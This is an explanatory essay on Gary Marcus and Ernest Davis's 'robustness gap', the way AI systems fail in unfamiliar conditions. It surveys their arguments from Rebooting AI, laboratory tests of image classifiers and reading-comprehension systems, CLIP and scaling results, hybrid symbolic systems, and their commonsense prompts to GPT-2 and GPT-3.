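# The robustness gap: Marcus and Davis on why AI fails in unfamiliar conditions

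## What Marcus and Davis mean by the robustness gap

The robustness gap is the difference between how well an AI system performs in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis named it in *Rebooting AI* (2019), a critique of the direction of AI research for general readers. A system with a wide gap does well on cases like those its developers used to build and test it, but fails, often unpredictably, when conditions change. Marcus gave two examples in an interview with The Economist, *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*. An autonomous vehicle may handle highways but make bad decisions on a crowded city street in a snowstorm, and a diagnostic program may do well with common diseases but frequently miss rare ones.

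Marcus is a cognitive scientist who taught psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and was running another company, Robust.AI, when the book came out. Davis is a computer scientist at the same university who studies commonsense reasoning, the attempt to give programs the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. He had worked on it for decades. His *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, which Long (2019) mentions in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, appeared in 1990.

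In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis said they wanted to tell general readers, journalists and decision-makers which of AI's accomplishments were real and which were stunts or hype. They also wanted to persuade researchers to change course, because they thought the dominant method, deep learning, could not lead to anything like human-level intelligence. The book's title refers to this second aim. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020) quotes them as writing that the current approach is not on a path to AI that is "safe, smart, or reliable". They doubted the method, but told InfoQ that the sky was the limit for what AI might bring in the long term.

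The book describes AI as it was in 2018 and early 2019. A footnote in its fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, dates one sentence to August 2018 and an edit of it to March 2019, and the book went on sale that September. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that AI at the time had some important successes, such as speech transcription, machine translation and photo tagging, and some astonishing ones that they considered basically frivolous, such as superhuman play at chess and Go. Language models were still young, and ChatGPT would not come out for another three years. TechTalks' review of the book, *Rebooting AI*, mentions OpenAI's GPT-2 mostly for the fear that people would use it to write fake news. Deep learning dominated research so much that it worried people besides Marcus. A month before the book came out, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Axios'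 *A reality check for AI hubris* that the field had become "a little too focused" on deep learning.

### Deep learning and the cases it learns from

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some connections more than others, and passes a result to the next layer. The connection strengths start out arbitrary. The developers feed in an example, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and a training program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The program then adjusts every connection strength slightly to reduce the error and goes on to the next example. After enough rounds, the network can label photographs it wasn't trained on, although nobody has written a rule for what a cat looks like.

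Training examples are drawn from a range of cases, some common and others rare. That range, with its frequencies, is the training distribution, and a case unlike those in it is out-of-distribution. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that deep learning often works very well when there is an immense amount of training data and future cases are fundamentally similar to it, but poorly when data are scarce or circumstances change. They added that the changes that cause trouble surprise people. For example, a program that learned to read black print on white may do badly with white print on black. Operators need to predict which changes are harmful in order to guard against them, but *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) reports that human operators of self-driving cars, facial recognition and language models find it extremely difficult to forecast which changes of task or environment will hurt performance.

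People who build such systems know the problem too. *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, a letter to practitioners from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes robustness to real-world conditions as one of the main obstacles to putting AI into use. It gives the example of a medical model that developers trained and tested at a single hospital. Such a model can score well there and do worse at another hospital with different equipment.

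How much this matters depends on the domain. Chess is a closed domain because its fixed rules determine every possible position. A chess program can also generate as much relevant practice as it needs by playing against itself. Driving and conversation are open-ended, since nobody can list every situation in advance and new ones keep appearing. Designers call the unusual situations they failed to cover edge cases. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus describes them as "out-of-the-ordinary circumstances" that often confound machine learning, and says that more complicated domains tend to have more of them.

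In its description of *Rebooting AI*, the publisher Penguin Random House summarizes the whole argument as a contrast between the closed systems with fixed rules where AI had succeeded so far and the open-ended real world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, draws a similar distinction. It calls mathematics the rare domain where the relevant world is the formal system itself, so a proof checker can judge an answer almost perfectly. In an open, changing world, the paper argues, nobody can generally certify that a system's model of the world matches the world. Brilliant results in mathematics or games are therefore little evidence on their own about the robustness gap, because Marcus and Davis's claim is about open-ended domains.

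### Three gaps

In the book's first chapter, "Mind the Gap", Marcus and Davis describe what they call the AI Chasm, the distance between the field's ambitions and its actual products. They trace it to three smaller gaps, the last of which is the robustness gap.

The gullibility gap is people's tendency to credit machines with understanding they lack. The idea is that people habitually read minds into things. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, Marcus and Davis connect this habit with owners calling a car "cranky" on a cold morning. The habit is harder to resist when a computer answers a question or gives directions, which only people used to do. Marcus was still using the term "gullibility gap" years later, in the podcast episode *487. Challenging AI’s Capabilities with Gary Marcus*.

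The illusory progress gap is the mistake of treating success on easy problems as progress on hard ones. A robot that climbs a set of stairs in a laboratory looks like a step towards a household robot, but a house contains endless obstacles that the laboratory does not. Marcus later described a scientific example in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient. A news report had said that a neural network solved the three-body problem, which is how three objects move under each other's gravity, 100 million times faster than conventional methods. The network had approximated a much simplified version, with two degrees of freedom instead of the usual ten, and only for objects of identical mass.

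The chapter also introduces the robustness gap as partly a mistake that people make. Developers find a method that works some of the time and assume that a bit more work and data will make it work all of the time. This account combines the claim that machines' performance drops, sometimes steeply, outside familiar conditions with a forecast that more work and data of the same kind will not remove the drop. The two need separate evidence, because even if the first were true of every system in 2019, the forecast could still turn out false.

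The three names overlap in use. In August 2018 Marcus and Davis asked Google Translate for the French of "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays." French uses one verb for a person who works and another for a device that functions, and the program used the one for devices. The fourth chapter treats this as an example of the illusory progress gap, because Translate's many good results fool people into thinking it understands the text. But the later results in the footnote mentioned above seem closer to the robustness gap. By March 2019 the program translated the sentence correctly, but it made the old mistake again when Marcus and Davis left off the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer".

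The newer term "jaggedness" overlaps with the robustness gap. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes AI systems that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. Jaggedness is the broader term because it applies to any uneven set of abilities, while Marcus and Davis's term refers specifically to what happens as conditions become less familiar.

### Why the field could live with it

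Marcus and Davis argue that a large industry could grow up around such fragile systems because most of the work AI did could tolerate error. According to Shortform's summary of the argument, for most of AI's history people used it where mistakes did little harm, such as to recommend books or choose a route to work. A reader who gets a poor recommendation ignores it, so nobody has much reason to study the odd cases in which the recommender goes wrong. Developers therefore learned to improve average performance and leave those cases alone.

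Google Search, for example, works as well as it does because the job demands little precision, Marcus and Davis write in the fourth chapter. The program only has to find documents on roughly the right topic, and the person who typed the query does the reading. Five years later, in a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the speaker observed that many deployed AI models still have a human verifier who corrects the output. The speaker's example was ChatGPT, whose user looks at the result, probably edits it, and laughs if it is rubbish. In both cases the user makes up for the system's lack of robustness. The same error rate can do more harm when nobody checks the output or the person checking has only half a second to react.

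The extract in The Economist uses photographs to illustrate the contrast. Automatic tagging that is right 90 percent of the time is fine for holiday pictures on Instagram, but nowhere near good enough for police searching surveillance images for suspects. Driving and medicine also need higher reliability. Marcus and Davis worried that developers were bringing habits from more forgiving tasks to this kind of work, including the assumption that a system is good enough if it works often enough to be useful.

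Marcus and Davis gave this worry its widest audience in a New York Times article published the same month as the book. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019) begins with Teslas in Autopilot mode crashing into stopped vehicles, then turns to Amazon's facial recognition system. The system worked well much of the time, but when it compared all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs, it produced 28 matches, all false.

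The face-matching case shows how a very low error rate can be unacceptable once someone acts on each error. Comparing 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photographs takes more than 13 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is about one in half a million comparisons, but also about one for every nineteen members. This is not quite a case of the robustness gap, since nothing in the article suggests that politicians' faces were unfamiliar to the system. The Autopilot crashes are closer to what the term means, because the same cars handled ordinary traffic for long stretches.

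### How a good average hides the gap

Developers usually judge a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and report its average score. If the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, almost all of them will be familiar to the system. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts called the standard approaches to testing "too generous".

Suppose a system errs in 0.1% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones. These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Marcus and Davis. If one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, errors on familiar cases add 0.0999% to the overall error rate and errors on unfamiliar cases add 0.05%, for a total of about 0.15%. If the owners then move the system somewhere new, where 5% of cases are unfamiliar, the two figures become 0.095% and 2.5%. The overall error rate rises to about 2.6%, roughly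 seventeen times what it was, even though the system has not changed.

We can compare this system with two other imaginary ones. The first has a tenth of the original's error rate on familiar cases but the same high error rate on unfamiliar ones. The second has the same modest error rate on both kinds of case.

| Error rate on familiar / unfamiliar cases | Overall error, 0.1% of cases unfamiliar | Overall error, 5% of cases unfamiliar |
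| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% / 50% (the original) | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% / 50% (better on familiar cases) | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 0.15% / 0.15% (equally good everywhere) | 0.15% | 0.15% |

On a benchmark where one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, the first and third systems score almost the same, and the second looks clearly better. In the new setting, the second is hardly better than the first, and the third easily beats both. Even a larger benchmark of the same kind, with 10,000 cases, would include only about ten unfamiliar ones, too few to measure the failure rate on them reliably. Real cases do not divide neatly into familiar and unfamiliar, and in an open-ended domain nobody knows the true share of unfamiliar ones.

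### The call for safety engineering

Marcus and Davis want AI developers to work as other engineers do, under laws and industry standards that were largely missing in 2019. This part of their remedy doesn't depend on making AI more intelligent. The extract in The Economist gives examples. Engineers build in margins: if they expect a lift never to carry more than half a ton, they make sure it can carry five. They state tolerances, whereas a machine-learning result is often like an engine that works 95 percent of the time, without a stated range of safe operating temperatures. They also plan for failures they cannot foresee. The space shuttle carried five identical computers and could fly on any one of them.

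Backups transfer to machine learning, provided the backup does not fail on the same cases as the main system. Safety margins are harder to apply. Engineers can measure the load on a lift and test it with more than it is meant to carry, but they have no such scale for the strangeness of a traffic scene. Marcus and Davis suggest that if a pedestrian detector seems good enough at 99.9999 percent correct, its makers should aim for 99.99999. But if they measure that extra decimal place on familiar cases, they have only moved from the first row of the table to the second. Marcus and Davis partly concede the difficulty when they say that the field cannot yet devise procedures to guarantee that a learned system works within a given tolerance.

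In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus says that robustness requires both the right engineering practice and the right "cognitive prerequisites", the abilities a system needs to understand its situation. In the New York Times, Marcus and Davis presented the public with two options. Society could keep the current kind of AI and greatly restrict what the machines are allowed to do, or researchers could build systems that grasp time, space and causality from the start. Marcus and Davis favoured the second option because they did not believe that a system that only gets better at finding statistical patterns would ever become trustworthy enough to do without the restrictions.

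## Why they expect deep learning to fail, and what laboratory tests show

In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, Marcus and Davis grant that deep learning is very good at finding correlations in its examples, but they are pessimistic because a correlation can mislead when the context changes. When they gave Google Translate the French for "I eat an avocado for lunch", its English version had the speaker eating a lawyer. French uses *avocat* for the fruit and for the profession, and the profession comes up far more often in writing, especially in the parliamentary records from which translation programs learn.

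Marcus and Davis argue that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, the building of a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. One user asked Siri for the nearest fast-food restaurant that was not McDonald's and got a list of three McDonald's. Correlations are little help with such a request because the word "not" has no particular association with Burger King or Wendy's. A conventional program could list the nearby restaurants and then remove every McDonald's.

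Reading also takes knowledge that the text leaves out. In a passage Marcus and Davis take from the children's book *Farmer Boy*, a boy asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, and Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket. To explain the slap, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in pockets, can drop them without noticing, and can feel through cloth whether they are still there. The reader also needs a cognitive model, an internal record of the story's people, things and events that changes as the story goes on. With this model, the reader can work out what Thompson would have done if he had felt a bulge in the pocket. Marcus and Davis say that deep learning has no direct way to represent such background knowledge and doesn't build such models.

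Marcus and Davis conclude that a deep learning system performs worse the further it strays from its training set. They saw a similar pattern in Google's Talk to Books, which searched 100,000 books for sentences resembling a question. When asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, it named Judas in six of its twenty answers. When they asked about "30 coins" instead, 10% of the answers named Judas, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. Three queries are weak evidence, and they varied the distance from the wording of the books, not from the training data. But they illustrate what Marcus and Davis mean by a system without a model of the event.

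The weak point of the argument is inferring what networks can do from how they are built. A network has no explicit list, rule or record of Mr. Thompson, but training might still produce something inside it that does the same job. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus calls intelligence "robust" if it applies its knowledge systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems, and carries that knowledge from one context to another as an ordinary adult would. It needn't be superhuman. He calls intelligence "pointillistic" if it works in many cases but fails, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look quite similar. A pointillistic system can still perform very well on average.

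### The identity-function experiment

Marcus's simplest evidence is an experiment he published in 1998 and retold in 2020. He trained a small network to output the same binary number it was given. The training examples were 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. He then tested the network on new numbers.

| Test input | Correct output | Network's typical output |
| --- | --- | --- |
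| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copied new even numbers correctly but turned odd numbers into even ones. The cause lies in the training rule. The network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every input connects to a layer of hidden units and every hidden unit connects to every output. After each example, the training program changes the weight of a connection by

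change in weight = learning rate × signal entering the connection × error signal at its far end.

The last input was 0 in every example, so the middle term was 0 for every connection leading out of it, and those weights stayed at their arbitrary starting values. The correct value of the last output was also always 0. Training therefore adjusted the connections into that output until it gave 0 regardless of the hidden units' values. The other three outputs learned to copy, but each output's incoming connections change only in response to that output's own error, so nothing they learned carried over to the fourth. When the last input is 1, the signal passes through untrained connections to an output that has learned to stay at 0.

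Marcus reports that adding hidden layers or units doesn't help, which follows from the same rule. But people see at once that the last digit should work like the others. He also cites his 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old infants learned a pattern such as "la ta ta" and recognized it in entirely new syllables.

In one sense the network made no mistake, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the training examples equally well. The experiment shows that a multilayer perceptron has no built-in preference for treating all positions alike, but many later networks do. A convolutional network, for example, uses the same weights at each position in an image, so what it learns at one position applies at all the others. Marcus limits his claim to "certain sorts" of network and says that success depends heavily on how the designer represents the problem.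 The result is also hard to extend to a model trained on much of the web, because odd binary numbers are not out-of-distribution for it. Marcus thinks the general problem survives in other forms, and mentions a more recent system that could correctly add as many as six 1s but failed at seven.

### Odd poses and distracting sentences

Marcus illustrates pointillistic intelligence with two experiments on larger systems, both now well out of date. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers recognize familiar objects at unfamiliar angles. They used detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, such as a school bus, to make pictures of the objects against a plain background. Their main classifier, Google's Inception-v3, was trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It named the objects correctly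 in 83.23% of pictures from common viewpoints, so it could recognize objects in artificial images. When the researchers rotated and moved the objects at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Turning an object by about 8 degrees could be enough to make the classifier misidentify something it had previously named correctly.

The 3% figure probably overstates the gap, because some random positions put the object very close to the camera or far from it, and people did not take the same test. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of the 30 objects in odd poses to the training data of another network, AlexNet. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned about those particular objects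 rather than how buses in general look from below. A much larger set of objects might have taught it more, but Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, point out that nobody had a large enough database of good 3D models to try.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added the missing comparison with people. People and networks chose between two names for each of 51 objects, so guessing would give 50%. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of the rotated objects right, and the best of five networks trained only for vision got 70.1%. The images were somewhat unfair to networks, since another network had got about half of the rotated poses wrong. But even on the other half, the best vision network got only 82%, while people were nearly perfect.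 When the researchers showed people each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards the networks' level, which suggests that people need extra processing time for unusual poses.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested models that handle both images and text. Claude 3.5 and the GPT-4 models still did much worse on rotated objects, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about as well as people. Gemini is also a deep learning system, so the weakness Alcorn and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of the method. Models may still fail on harder questions about the same objects. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve such models detected that an object had turned 87.8% of the time on average, but failed systematically when estimating the angle.

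Marcus takes his text example from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They used SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by picking out words from the paragraph. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For example, one question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

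Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures, on a 100-point scale, how closely an answer's words match the correct answer. That version of the test tried several distracting sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most. With a single sentence picked at random, the systems averaged about 47, while people dropped only from 92.6 to 89.2. The comparison supports Marcus's description, because the systems were matching words while people were following the meaning. It is weaker evidence against deep learning in particular, because one of the sixteen systems was a simple logistic regression, with no deep network, and its score also fell by more than half.

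### Sutton's reply and Marcus's answer

Those who expected scaling to solve such problems could point to the history of the field. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their systems, but simpler methods that use more computation repeatedly outperform them. Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* quotes Sutton's claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". On this view, the failures above are a reason to train larger systems on more data, and building in a theory of wallets and pockets would hinder progress.

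Marcus answers that Sutton's examples come from closed domains (games, speech recognition and object classification), while common sense is open-ended. He gives the example of Apollo 13, whose crew and engineers had to improvise an air filter while the astronauts were running out of air. The kind of practice that produces a champion Go program would not have prepared a system for that problem.

The answer works well for Go and less well for object recognition. An image classifier may have a fixed list of 1,000 labels, but photographs can vary without limit, and Marcus himself cites an overturned school bus as evidence that AI has trouble with the open world. Image recognition is therefore a fair test of whether scaling narrows the gap.

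### What broader training data did for image recognition

The early results supported Marcus and Davis. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested existing classifiers on new collections of real images, including sketches and objects photographed from unusual viewpoints. Accuracy fell substantially, and techniques that had worked against artificial distortions such as added noise gave little consistent benefit. Even models trained on 1,000 times more data were "far from closing the accuracy gaps".

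A year later OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest, so it can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on it. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on seven shifted test sets and called the difference a "robustness gap". Their term is narrower than Marcus and Davis's, since it refers to a measured drop on particular tests and does not include a forecast. CLIP reduced this gap by up to 75% compared with ordinary ImageNet models.

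The gap shrank partly because CLIP had not specialized in ImageNet, the familiar side of the comparison. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier on top of CLIP with ImageNet's training images, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The improvement was still real, because CLIP did much better on the shifted sets than older models with the same ImageNet score.

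Radford and colleagues were themselves cautious about CLIP. It correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy benchmark, and a logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. They searched the training data and found almost no images like those digits. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". It avoids the problem by training on so much varied data that, with luck, every new input will resemble something in that data.

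Researchers then tried to find out which part of the training method had improved robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, so they could train one model on captions and another on labels using the same images. They found that robustness depended on the variety of the images. Training on captions instead of labels made no difference, and neither did changing the number of images when the mixture stayed the same. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes the finding about captions, but later work has mostly supported the one about variety.

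A model trained on varied images might recognize a dog in any style because it has learned well enough what a dog is, or because its training data already included every style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images in a web collection commonly used to train CLIP models. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, it did markedly worse on drawings. They conclude that web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalization.

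"Illusion" seems too strong in light of *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, in which Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) directly controlled the mixture of styles in the training data. A small CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs recognized 19.5% of sketches in their test. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%. The other styles therefore provided a bit over two fifths of the possible gain, which is real but far from complete generalization. The models also had difficulty combining familiar objects and styles in new ways. Those that had seen sketches of some objects did slightly worse on sketches of other objects than models that had seen no sketches, perhaps because they had learned to associate sketches only with the objects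 they had seen sketched.

Model size matters as well. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) altered images in six ways and counted how often 36 models misclassified an image they had previously got right. On average, having ten times as many training images was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and having ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. By their formula, the failure rate would be about 23% at 22 billion images, the largest training set in the study, and reducing it to 10% with data alone would take more than ten thousand times as many images. But one model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3% after training on a much smaller, carefully selected collection.

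Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than raw scale. That seems to understate their own result for model size, although the larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The role of the training method is less clear. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compared CLIP and DINOv2 models of the same design and size and found that neither was consistently more robust. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which tested whether models can judge from images how far a task has progressed, a change of camera angle hurt small and medium-sized models most. GPT-5 scored the same on one measure and worse on another.

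Scaling narrowed the gap in image recognition by more than Marcus and Davis led readers to expect. But more data of the same kind did little, and much of the improvement came from making unfamiliar cases familiar, which fits their diagnosis quite well. It is unclear how far the same strategy can go in a domain where new situations keep appearing.

### Hybrid systems

Marcus and Davis's remedy is to combine learning with the older tradition of explicit symbols and rules. Marcus had already argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence. The two told InfoQ they thought a system with common sense would need a built-in grasp of time, space and causality, which they also called for in the New York Times, and probably some initial knowledge of objects and people. It should reason explicitly about how concepts relate,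 and draw on one body of world knowledge for every task instead of learning each task in isolation. A learning mechanism would add to that knowledge through observation and interaction.

The identity experiment shows the appeal of symbols. A programmer who writes "output = x" has a rule that works for 1111 as well as for 1110, even if the program has never processed an odd number. The variable x stands for any number, so the rule needs no examples. But such rules don't learn by themselves, and Marcus and Davis admit in the book that classical AI hasn't solved language understanding either. Its hand-written templates fail when a sentence is phrased in a new way. They therefore propose a hybrid system that uses neural networks to learn from data and symbols to represent abstract knowledge.

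In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus says that successful hybrids already exist. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, combined neural networks with a search through a symbolic tree of possible moves. OpenAI's robot hand for Rubik's Cube used a symbolic algorithm to choose the moves and a neural network to make them. Google Search combined neural networks with a database of explicit facts. These examples show that hybrids can work, but Go and Rubik's Cube are closed domains, so they are open to the objection that Marcus made to Sutton. Search is open-ended, but he and Davis use it as an example of a task that requires little precision.

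Today's language models can write a program, run it and use the result, or look up facts in a database. A model that does this is a hybrid by the standard Marcus applied to AlphaGo and the robot hand, because a symbolic system does part of the work. It can copy every digit of a binary number correctly by running the one-line program above. On that reading, the industry has adopted the approach Marcus said it would need, and the improvement in reliability is evidence for his view.

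Sutton's supporters can reasonably reply that a program interpreter is a general tool for using computation and contains no knowledge of wallets, pockets or causes. The network learned when to use it, what program to write and how to interpret the output from large amounts of data and training, without a built-in theory of time and space. Tool use therefore supports Marcus's claim that symbols are useful for exact operations, but not the stronger claim that robust AI needs built-in world knowledge and explicit cognitive models. It also leaves a possible weakness of the kind Marcus and Davis would look for, because a network that misinterprets an unfamiliar situation can write a flawless program for the wrong problem.

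## Tests of assistants, chatbots and language models

Marcus and Davis gathered much of their evidence about language by asking commercial products questions. The Siri example came from a stranger, who sent Marcus a screenshot on Twitter, but most of the others were their own. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* they describe questioning Alexa during a drive. Alexa answered every question like "Is an Audi a vehicle?" correctly but did badly on others, such as "Can an Audi use gas?" and "Is a shark a vehicle?"

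Some of the failures had little to do with deep learning. WolframAlpha, a question-answering program from 2009 that draws on large built-in databases, could give the volume of an icosahedron (a solid with 20 faces) "with edge length of 2.3 meters". When Marcus and Davis wrote "whose edges are 2.3 meters long" instead, it returned general facts about icosahedrons but not the volume. They acknowledge the same weakness in hand-written templates, so trouble with rewording is not by itself evidence against neural networks.

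In the summer of 2019 Marcus and Davis repeated many of their tests and posted the results on the book's updates page.

| Question or sentence | Result in the book | Result in summer 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to Books: who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver? | Judas in 6 of 20 answers | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with "30 coins" | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with "sold out" and "30 coins" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
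| Google Search: who is currently on the Supreme Court? | John Roberts only | Correct list |
| Google Translate: the electrician who works on Sundays | Wrong, then corrected | Correct |
| The same, with "engineer" | Wrong | Wrong |

The repairs were narrow. Google now listed the current justices, but when Marcus and Davis asked who was on the court in 1980, it highlighted John Jay, the first chief justice, who took office in 1789. Translate correctly translated the electrician sentence with "does not work" but not with "didn't work". A rival program, DeepL, got all of these variants right but failed when the wording was "does not work any more".

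Talk to Books had improved on one question, which asked for the seven Horcruxes in *Harry Potter*. Marcus and Davis suspected that someone had since published a book with an explicit list of them. If so, the program improved because the case had become familiar, as CLIP did with sketches and paintings.

Facebook's assistant M, which the company began testing in 2015, could book plane tickets and restaurant tables, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) reported that a team of humans answered the questions M could not understand, and that the test never grew much beyond 2,000 users. Facebook closed M in January 2018. The closure is weak evidence about the technology, since companies drop products for many reasons, but the use of a human team suggests that Facebook didn't trust the software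 alone with whatever users might ask.

### What a hand-picked failure can prove

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis*, was unconvinced by this kind of evidence. Cho had only looked through the book quickly on a flight, but thought it a good summary for general readers. He pointed out that machine-learning researchers had themselves discovered many of the failures it described and were trying to fix them. He said Marcus and Davis had found most of the rest by playing with products, and he disliked seeing "a scientific argument made based on a few manually selected examples". He also thought that the book offered no verified, or even verifiable, way to reboot AI, and that too many of its proposals depended on phrases like "seems to" and "will need to".

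The complaint about credit doesn't make the failures less real. The complaint about the remedy is fair, since the book had no example of a working system with robust common sense. The complaint about selection matters most for the robustness gap, because the gap is a claim about how often and where systems fail.

Marcus and Davis asked Talk to Books where Harry Potter met Hermione Granger. None of its twenty answers named the place or came from the novel in which the two characters meet. This one failure was enough to disprove Quartz's claim that Talk to Books "will answer any question".

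A single failure does not show how often a system fails. If a system answers 99% of questions of some kind correctly, someone who tries 150 of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78). The same person would also find mistakes in a system that is right only half the time. Readers cannot tell these two systems apart from one mistake printed in a book. They need to know how many questions the testers asked and how they chose them.

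### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts

Marcus later tested language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In January 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had continued badly. *My Bet*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reproduces most of them. GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five, and it gave 24 as the total number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was accidental evidence against the idea that a system can learn to understand the world from data alone.

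GPT-3 followed a few months later, with 116 times as many parameters. OpenAI didn't give Marcus and Davis access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis (2020) printed six of the failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis wrote that more data had made the text more fluent but not more trustworthy.

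Marcus and Davis (2020) published the full results of their 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures (45%) and 16 flawed answers, but they call these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried the prompts first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it answered well.

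The full list also shows that Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt at two settings, one that always picks the likeliest continuation and one that adds some randomness. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At the first setting, GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. At the second, it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis scored as a success. In another prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 gave a sensible continuation at the first setting, but at the second it digressed about the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the failure in both cases, so people who read only the article would have got too low an opinion of GPT-3. But the pairs also support the article's main complaint, because a change of setting was enough to turn a good answer into nonsense.

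### Can any prompt get the right answer?

The writer Gwern (2020), who had spent a week trying out the model, argued in *GPT-3* that such tests mostly measure the tester's skill. Gwern wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." GPT-3 continues whatever kind of text the prompt resembles, so a badly written prompt can produce a bad answer even when the model could have given a good one. For example, GPT-3 did much better at arithmetic when the numbers had commas. It scored below chance on a benchmark about word meanings in OpenAI's paper, but better prompts raised its score above 70%.

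Marcus and Davis had expected this defence. They reported that GPT-3 gave the right answer about grape juice if the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered two choices. They objected that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. A correct answer to a two-way choice is also weak evidence of knowledge, since random guessing would be right half the time.

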